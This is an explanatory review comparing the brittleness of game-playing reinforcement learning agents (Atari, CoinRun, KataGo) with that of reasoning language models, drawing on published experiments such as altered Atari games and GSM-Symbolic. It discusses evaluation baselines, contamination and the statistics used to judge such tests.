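# Are reasoning models brittle in the way game-playing AI was? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

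## What are reasoning models, and what does it mean to call one brittle?

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other companies soon followed. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and for years its best-known products were game-playing programs. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, opens with the most famous of them, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

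Critics called such game-playing agents brittle, meaning that they mastered one environment but failed when it changed. Since 2024, researchers have made similar criticisms of reasoning models. The two kinds of system share a training method but differ in most other ways, and some of these differences affect what a test of brittleness can show.

### Reinforcement learning in a video game

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven Atari 2600 games. One was Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In this set-up, the *state* is the situation the agent faces, represented by the last four screen images. An *action* is a joystick move, and the *reward* is the change in the score after it. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action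 in each state, and training improves this rule.

The network began with random weights and no information about the game. For each state it put out one number per available action, an estimate of the total reward to come if the agent took that action and played well afterwards, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. Training then corrected these estimates on moves drawn at random from a store of past play. If a move earned reward r and led to a new state s′, the improved estimate for that move was

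r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount on future reward, Q(s′, a′) is the network's own estimate for action a′ in the new state, and the maximum runs over all the actions available there. At first the agent moved entirely at random. Over the first million frames the experimenters lowered the share of random moves to one in ten, and the rest of the time the agent took the action with the highest estimate.

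After ten million frames of training, the agents beat all earlier reinforcement learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for every game, but they trained separate weights for each one and scored each agent on the game it had trained on.

### Making a reasoning model

Training a reasoning model starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek has documented the whole process in unusual detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. That text included a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some pages contained answers generated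 by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore produce plausible attempts at a solution before reinforcement learning began.

The next stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning, where the four terms from Breakout also apply. The state is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the final answer. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems automatically, describes the generic training step. The model writes several candidate solutions, a verifier scores each one 1 or 0, and a weight update makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

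DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, applied this step directly to the base model, without showing it any worked examples first. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training formula compared each answer's reward with those of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43 (ignoring a second reward for putting the answer in the required format). Each correct answer therefore gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, while two further terms limit how much the model changes at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024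 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

For mathematics, the checker compared only the final answer with a reference answer, and the team left out proofs because a program could not easily judge them. A solution that reached the right answer through a faulty step, or through a shortcut that happened to work on the training problems, therefore received the same reward as one that used a sound, general method. This is a reason to suspect brittleness, but it is not evidence that the model relied on shortcuts.

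R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable solutions, which reduced accuracy to 59.0% on the same AIME. A round of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems recovered most of the loss. The team then fine-tuned on about 800,000 further examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general requests. The final model scored 79.8%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. Reinforcement learning is therefore only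 one possible cause when a reasoning model is brittle.

### Differences that bear on brittleness

All that the Atari network had to go on was pixels, a score and a set of moves. Had somebody altered Breakout, it would have had no other knowledge to fall back on. A reasoning model has absorbed descriptions of a vast number of games, puzzles and methods, and a tester can explain a new rule to it in plain English. The same reading creates a difficulty, since the model may already have met the test. (The contrast in prior knowledge is one of degree. The first AlphaGo learned from human expert games before it played against itself.)

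Reasoning models also train on many tasks. The reinforcement learning data for DeepSeek-R1 included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general requests. This variety should make a model less dependent on any one task's quirks, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a task is new to the model. For an agent trained only on Breakout, every other game is new. DeepSeek-R1's logic problems included Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. A tester who picks a logic puzzle therefore cannot assume that the model has never practised that kind.

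A reasoning model can also write out a chain of thought before it answers. The Atari network went from screen to move in a single pass, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens first, and more on a hard problem than on an easy one. This gives it a chance to notice and repair a mistake. Guo and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in R1-Zero's output during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after step 8,000. These words are weak evidence of actual repair, however. Hu and colleagues cite research in which reflection rarely changed the answer the model had already reached.

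Many newer systems can also use tools, whereas DeepSeek-R1 could use neither a search engine nor a calculator. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes the usual pattern: the model reasons, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and reasons again. Tools change what a test measures, because a model that solves a large puzzle by writing and running a short program shows a different ability from one that lists every move itself.

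A model that is good at reasoning is not automatically good at using tools. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, compares a version trained for reasoning without tool-use data with a competing model, Qwen3A-35B-Base. After both received the same introductory agent training, the AliceAI version did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Two different models can differ for many reasons, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Adding tool-use data to pretraining narrowed the gap substantially, which is stronger evidence.

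### Telling brittleness from other failures

A model is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change that should matter little to anyone who understands the task. For example, it might solve a word problem about Anna's apples but fail the same problem about Boris's pears. Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did consistently worse when the prompt included a few worked examples, which would hardly hurt a human student. Whether this counts as brittleness depends on the size of the drop. Deciding which changes should matter little also takes judgement, because a small edit to the wording of a problem can greatly change its mathematics.

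*Contamination* is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. It can make a model look capable on the original problems and brittle on altered ones, when it has in fact memorised the originals. A model that has seen a contest problem with its published solution may give the same answer even after a tester changes a number. The DeepSeek team tried to prevent contamination by deleting any training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The team acknowledge that the filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 AIME took place early in the year and the base model's training text ran to July 2024, so the filter was the main protection for that contest. The base model scored 15.6% on it, which suggests that it could not just recite the solutions, although later training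 might have made a partly memorised one easier to retrieve.

Some failures are a matter of luck, because a language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random and can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

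pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains no correct one. A model that gets 50 of 200 attempts right has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.95. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). Its chance of success varied widely between problems: it was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for the three that the team printed as examples. If the chance had been 28.8% for every problem, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. Comparing the two scores helps in judging brittleness. If altering a problem lowers pass@1 but not pass@100, the model can still find the solution but does so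 less reliably. If both collapse, its ability to solve the altered problem is in doubt. This reasoning fails where guessing is easy, because someone who guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@1 of 0.25 and will choose the right option at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time.

An *evaluation artifact* is a failure caused by a test's design or scoring rather than by a lack of the ability being tested. Researchers used to grade generated programs by how closely their text resembled a reference solution, but a correct program can look nothing like the reference. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on resemblance than correct ones, and they graded programs by running them against tests instead. Length limits can also produce artifacts. The DeepSeek team capped answers at 32,768 tokens, and under any such cap, a model that is still reasoning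 correctly when it reaches the limit gets the same zero as a model whose reasoning has gone wrong.

### Why a test needs a baseline

A low score on altered problems does not by itself show that a model is brittle. The tester also needs the same model's score on the original problems, with the same prompt, length limit and tools, and people's scores on both versions. Suppose a model's score falls from 90% to 60% after the alteration. If people's scores fall from 90% to 65%, the altered problems are mostly just harder, and only 5 points of the model's 30-point drop need another explanation. If people's scores fall only from 90% to 88%, 28 points of the model's drop need another explanation.

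Comparing a model's score with a human score requires similar test conditions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, people did better than DeepSeek-R1, but they had doctoral-level training and could use the web, while the model had no search engine. Small tests also make scores noisier. The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so a single problem changes a single-attempt score by over 3 points. Guo and colleagues averaged 64 answers per problem, which removes most of the randomness in the model's sampling but doesn't reduce the effect of which 30 problems were on the test.

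Researchers have used four main kinds of test to look for brittleness in reasoning models. In the first, they alter maths problems and compare accuracy before and after. Some alterations leave the answer unchanged, while others are small edits that make the original method fail. In the second, they take a puzzle with simple rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and enlarge it until the model fails. In the third, they give models tasks that would take a skilled person minutes, hours or longer, and record how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In the fourth, they place models in unfamiliar games and observe whether they can work out the rules by playing.

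## What did critics show about game-playing agents?

Critics of game-playing agents made five main objections. Here is each one as a claim, with a result that would refute it.

| Objection | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Change | A trained agent fails after a small alteration to its game. | The agent's score holds up about as well as a person's. |
| Size | An agent that has mastered small instances of a task fails on larger ones. | Its score falls no faster than the extra difficulty explains. |
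| Length | An agent fails when success depends on a long series of actions. | Agents learn and finish long tasks reliably. |
| Novelty | An agent cannot cope with new rules or goals unless someone retrains it. | It adapts after an explanation or a few tries. |
| Adversary | An opponent who looks for weak spots can beat an agent that is otherwise superhuman. | A determined search finds no such weak spot. |

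Researchers tested small changes many times, sometimes with good controls, but tested larger instances and new goals much less.

### Small changes to a familiar game

A well-known early experiment used Breakout, the game of paddle, ball and bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the standard game with A3C, then one of the strongest reinforcement learning methods, and tested them on altered versions without further training. They raised the paddle by a few pixels in one version and put a wall in the middle of the screen in another, so the player had to aim around it. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game with the raised paddle and 9.6 with the wall. The team's own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules between objects and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 35.2 with the wall.

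This evidence is weaker than it looks. Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so we can't calculate how much its score fell. They trained it for 200,000 frames, a fiftieth of what Mnih and colleagues used for their Atari agents, and it may never have played the original game well. Their own system also received a list of objects, whereas ordinary A3C saw only pixels. When they gave A3C the object information too, its score with the raised paddle rose to 11.1, but scores varied so much between games that the increase may mean little.

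*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a better-controlled test. It used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which five enemies patrol a grid and the player earns points the first time it travels along each line segment. The team built an editable copy of the game, trained an agent on the ordinary version, and then filled in one of the board's 88 segments before play began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. In further tests they filled in up to four segments, or started the player in a random place. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed a single segment.

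The experimenters also checked whether the altered games were simply harder. Agents trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained with random starting places earned 90%. These changes therefore added little difficulty, and most of the original agent's loss came from failing to transfer what it had learned. When the experimenters removed enemies, however, even an agent trained on that version earned only 14%, so a low score there is poor evidence of brittleness.

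### How an agent can win at Pong without following the ball

Unlike these two experiments, a later study explains why an agent would depend so heavily on details, at least in the game Pong. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the opponent misses.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions a person can read. Each agent turns the screen into named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then chooses a move with a decision tree over those quantities. One Pong agent's tree compared the vertical position of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

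This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball as well. It returns the ball, wins points and receives the same reward as an agent that follows the ball itself, so training does not favor one policy over the other. The opponent's paddle may even be easier to follow, because the ball flickers on the screen.

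To test this explanation, the team made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. This would hardly affect a person who follows the ball, but the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, including those of ordinary deep networks trained on pixels. Heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced those networks had not revealed the problem, since they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. The team then removed the opponent from the inputs of their readable agent and retrained it, and the new agent could play whether or not the paddle was visible.

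The Pong result shows that when two policies earn the same reward in the training environment, we can't tell from a high score there which one an agent has learned. To find out, we need a test that separates the cues the two policies rely on.

### Games made easier

Most alterations could make a game harder without the experimenter noticing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by making games easier, or at least no harder. They edited the memory of running Atari games to produce 32 variants of 17 games, then tested agents trained only on the originals.

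They also ran a human study on 15 of the variants, with 128 participants in the final data. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a scored 15 minutes, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. People did better on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars, and Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. The agents mostly did much worse on the variants. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that play from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

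The scores below are for three of the agents and for people, with the original game first and the variant second.

| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
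| Boxing: player's figure turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

In Freeway, the most striking case, the player guides a chicken across a road. When the cars were stopped, so that the chicken only had to walk, DQN (a later version of the 2013 Atari network) never got across. IMPALA did slightly better than it had with moving cars, so not all agents trained with reinforcement learning fail this way.

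The human comparison is harder to interpret for Boxing and Pong. People scored so low on the original Boxing that their scores could hardly fall when the colour changed. In Pong, DQN's score after its collapse was about the same as people's score on the original game. Participants also always played the variant last, so some of their improvement must have come from practice.

Kangaroo needs a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch, because that scores more points. Without monkeys, this policy scores zero. *HackAtari*, an earlier paper by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), also reports results for PPO agents trained directly on altered games. On Kangaroo without monkeys, these agents scored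 zero too, so a zero there does not show a failure to transfer.

The same control gives the opposite result for Pong. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game averaged −12.6 against the opponent that stops moving, while PPO agents trained against that opponent averaged 18.1, so the altered game was learnable. In a version of Boxing where the player can punch with only one arm, agents trained on the ordinary game averaged 1.9 and agents trained on the altered version averaged 82.2.

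These experiments support the change objection well for agents trained on a single fixed game, but how much performance drops depends on the agent's design. Blüml and colleagues found that agents given objects instead of pixels as input coped with colour changes, but still performed much worse after most changes to the gameplay.

### New levels, and the missing test of larger ones

To test whether agents learn a skill or memorise particular levels, researchers used games that generate their own levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested agents on mazes. Agents could memorise many specific mazes, and common precautions such as random starting positions often failed to prevent it, according to the summary in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018).

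Cobbe and colleagues then measured how many training levels an agent needs to play new ones well. In their game, CoinRun, a character must cross a level from left to right without touching an obstacle. The only reward is a coin at the far right. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the team repeated the experiment five times. They then tested the agents on unseen levels from the same generator.

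Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. A person who had learned to play ten levels would hardly need thousands more to play the next one. The agent trained on unlimited levels did best on the test.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) at the same laboratory, OpenAI, extended the experiment to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, which is roughly how Atari games work. These agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games, but their scores when the order was shuffled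 showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

None of these experiments tests the size objection as the table states it. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones and were no larger on average, so the experiments show only that agents failed on new instances after training on too few. The CoinRun paper also describes a maze game with mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide, but the training and test mazes both came from that range. Testing size would require training on small mazes and testing on big ones. Critics later gave reasoning models puzzles that vary size directly, such as the Tower of Hanoi, so the later evidence bears on size in a way the CoinRun result does not.

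### Long tasks with distant rewards

Montezuma's Revenge was the standard example of a game too long for reinforcement learning. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap and avoid a rolling skull before reaching a key, which gives the first points. In 2015 DeepMind published an improved version of its Atari network, which did well on many of 49 games but scored zero on this one.

The reason is the training method, since an agent that starts with random moves and never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from. If only one sequence of 20 moves led to the key and the agent chose among four moves at each step, random play would succeed about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or once in a trillion. The real game allows many routes, so the odds are better than that, but they still worsen quickly as the required sequence gets longer.

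In the *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues removed the rolling barrels from Donkey Kong, leaving the player free to climb to the top. The human players all reached 50,000 points, but PPO agents trained on this easier version scored zero, apparently because they never got far enough to receive a reward. The agents trained for 10 million frames, which is short by Atari standards, so longer training might have changed the result.

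A reward can also come too late to be useful even if the agent does receive it. In Skiing, the game subtracts points for time at every step and pays for the gates that the skier has passed only at the end of the run. It is then hard to connect the payment with the turns that earned it. In the study that exposed the Pong shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues found that ordinary deep agents did worse at Skiing than random play. Agents with extra rewards for approaching the gates and for speed reached human level. (These agents also had irrelevant inputs removed, so the rewards may not deserve all the credit.)

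The length objection did not last as a claim about what reinforcement learning could do on Atari. Blüml and colleagues note that by 2020 agents had reached superhuman scores on every game in the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. One method was to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it had something to learn from before it scored any points.

These agents failed during training because they could not discover what to do. Critics of reasoning models usually describe a different problem, in which small mistakes accumulate while a capable model carries out a long task. This difference matters for later comparisons because an agent can have either problem without the other.

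### New goals in Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared DeepMind's Atari network with human players on Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The network had trained on the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play, while the professional player in the comparison had practised for two hours.

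The more important part of the paper's argument was about goals. Someone who can play Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to touch every floe exactly once, because they understand the game well enough to "invent or accept new goals". The Atari network could not do this because it had no input for specifying a different goal. A programmer had to write a new reward and retrain the network.

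Lake and colleagues based their objection on the network's design. They did not test the network on the altered goals, and they did not need to, because the design determines the result. The objection is correct about that network and others built like it, but it cannot be extended to a system that takes instructions in English, which has to be tested by experiment.

Lake and colleagues considered the objection that their comparison was unfair because a human player starts with years of experience of objects, movement and other games, while the network starts with none. They accepted this difference but argued that machines should face the same kind of learning problem as people, who never start from scratch and have rich prior knowledge to draw on. They saw the lack of prior knowledge as the problem to fix, which leaves open the possibility that a system with a great deal of it would do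 much better.

Kansky and colleagues came closest to measuring this with a Breakout variant that had no bricks and launched three balls, so that the task became juggling. A perfect player would lose no points. A3C averaged −39.4, or −17.5 with object information, and the team's planning system averaged −0.1. The physics of the game stayed the same and only the task changed, but the earlier doubts about A3C's short training also apply here.

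### Opponents who look for weak spots

The best evidence for the adversary objection comes from Go, and it appeared well after the other criticisms. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

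The attacking program was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. Its most effective method was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacking program had never trained against, and a strong human player learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

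Wang and colleagues used a great deal of computation to search for a weakness in KataGo, whereas Witty and colleagues altered Amidar without looking for changes that would hurt the agent. The KataGo result shows that an agent with an excellent average record can still have a blind spot that an amateur would not have, and that an opponent can find it. It doesn't suggest that KataGo is unreliable in ordinary play, where it remains superhuman.

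*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this attack: training the program on hand-built positions that showed the attack, alternating rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The program had apparently learned to recognise the examples without learning the general danger. Of the five objections, this one has the most direct support in a system that was strong by any ordinary standard.

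### What Marcus, Irpan and Chollet concluded

Critics who agreed about the experiments drew different conclusions from them. Vicarious, the company where Kansky and colleagues worked, was promoting an alternative when it described these agents' apparent intelligence as "simply stimulus-response mappings that rely on brittle cues".

The psychologist Gary Marcus took a similar view in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Enthusiasts had praised an Atari agent for learning to dig a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout and send the ball behind them. Marcus argued that the agent had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in particular situations. He cited the altered Breakout games as part of his evidence. He proposed keeping deep learning and combining it with systems that manipulate symbols.

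The scores don't fully support that inference. An agent that fails when the paddle moves up a few pixels has not learned a rule that covers the new position, but it might still have learned something general about walls and balls and failed at something else, such as locating the paddle. The Pong study provides stronger evidence on this point because it identified the cue and then removed it.

Alex Irpan, a reinforcement learning researcher at Google, made a more practical complaint in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), which was that the methods needed enormous amounts of practice and their results could depend on the random seed. Irpan also argued that a researcher who cares about only one environment is free to overfit to it, but should then expect poor results anywhere else. Irpan thought the methods could still come to work, and hoped that knowledge carried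 over from other tasks would eventually reduce the amount of learning needed.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that skill alone, at a game or any other task, is little evidence of a system's ability to generalise, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. One of the paper's examples was OpenAI Five, which beat champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

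If Irpan was right, broader experience should make agents less brittle, and that would be real progress. On Chollet's view, the same improvement might only mean that developers had raised the agents' skill through more training. To judge whether it was progress, he would need to know how much training it took and how far the test tasks were from the training tasks.

### The reply that wider training would help

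Many researchers answered that the agents were brittle because their training was narrow. If an agent always starts Amidar from the same position, training doesn't reward it for learning to play from others. There was good evidence for this explanation. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with up to 50 random moves, the agent's reward on the altered boards nearly doubled. Longer training on the ordinary game made the agent slightly worse at altered ones. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that forcing some random moves during training improved scores on new levels more than any of the standard statistical remedies for overfitting that they tried.

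Bigger networks helped too, at least when the training was varied. In the 16-game experiment, Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. But in Amidar, Witty and colleagues had found that some reductions in network size brought a small improvement. A large network trained on a single board may use its extra capacity to memorise that board, though neither team tested this explanation.

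But more levels only help with the features that vary between them. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen et al., 2018) showed that generated levels can stop an agent from overfitting to a fixed set, but that the agent may then overfit to the generator and do badly on levels produced by a different process. Likewise, the opponent's paddle follows the ball in every game of ordinary Pong, however many the agent plays.

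CoinRun itself had this flaw. Training on thousands of varied levels taught agents to handle new obstacles, but the coin was always at the far right, so an agent could earn full reward by running to the end of the level and ignoring the coin. Delfosse and colleagues report in *HackAtari* that Langosco and colleagues (2022) found agents doing this.

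## Do reasoning models fail when a maths problem is changed slightly?

The strongest models usually lose only a few points of accuracy when someone rewords a maths problem or presents it in an odd layout. Smaller models can lose much more, and strong ones also do worse when an edit changes the mathematics as well as the wording. Early results looked worse, and they have improved partly because of better models and partly because of closer inspection of the first tests.

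### New numbers in old problems

The best-known test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), appeared in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. It was based on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. GSM8K was so popular that its questions might have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore turned 100 of the questions into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers while keeping the solution steps the same.

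One of the questions is about a child who has 62 toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The solver adds the three known numbers and subtracts the sum from 62 to get 14 bouncy balls. A new version changes the child's name and the numbers of toys, but the steps are the same.

The team generated 50 versions of every question and tested 25 models on them. Only two of the models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, were reasoning models. When only the names in a question were changed, scores stayed fairly close to those on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, especially for small models.

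The team also made the problems longer. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. In the longest version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills above $10 get a 25% discount, so the answer is $18. A person would also make more mistakes on the longer version, so a lower score there is weak evidence of brittleness.

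The table gives the accuracy of five models, in percent.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

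The last column shows the result that made the paper famous, from problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B, an ordinary model from Meta, subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

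Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points when irrelevant details were added to the questions. GPT-4o lost 32, and the reasoning models did only somewhat better, with o1-preview losing about 19 and o1-mini 27. One question gives the current prices of school supplies that Liam buys and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Liam should pay $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

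Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, then asked them the version with the clause. Some models did no better than before, while several weaker ones improved a lot. The team concluded that the models' reasoning may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. Marcus had made the same criticism of the Breakout agents.

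### Objections from statistics and arithmetic

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) re-analysed the published scores. They compared each model's results on the original questions and on those with new names and numbers using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model were equally good at both sets. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better.

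Two of those four results are doubtful for another reason. In the published table, the basic version of Gemma-7b and the version trained to follow instructions have identical scores and identical spreads on the new questions. The same is true of Llama3-8b, and this looks like a copying error.

Scores may have fallen even where the difference was not statistically significant, because with only 100 original questions the test can easily miss a drop of five or six points. When Ivanova and colleagues compared sets of seven largely unrelated models, they did find weak evidence of an overall decline.

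Mirzadeh and colleagues had also treated the spread of scores across the 50 test sets as a warning sign, because they would not expect it from a student who understood the problems. But some spread is inevitable for anyone who makes occasional slips. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the number it gets right out of N questions has variance

N · p · (1 − p)

For N = 100 and p = 0.82, the standard deviation is about 3.8 questions. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% with a standard deviation of 3.4, so its scores varied no more than random errors would make them vary. The formula also explains why the spread grew on harder questions, since the variance rises as accuracy falls towards 50%.

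The new numbers were often larger, too. The toy template draws totals between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original question, which has 62 toys. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes in addition, and used this to estimate their chance of getting all three of the template's sums right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is equal to most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covers a single template, so it doesn't show how much of the general decline was due to arithmetic, but a model may understand a problem and still add large numbers incorrectly.

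In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that the declines are not significant under these assumptions. They do not think more statistical testing would add much to their main argument.

In the re-analysis, Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models still did significantly worse when a problem contained an irrelevant clause, and they regarded this as the most interesting result in the paper.

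### Is the extra clause really irrelevant?

Apple released the templates but not the questions with irrelevant clauses, so nobody outside the company could check them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used substitutes written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of the results were usable. With these clauses, accuracy dropped about as much as it had in 2024.

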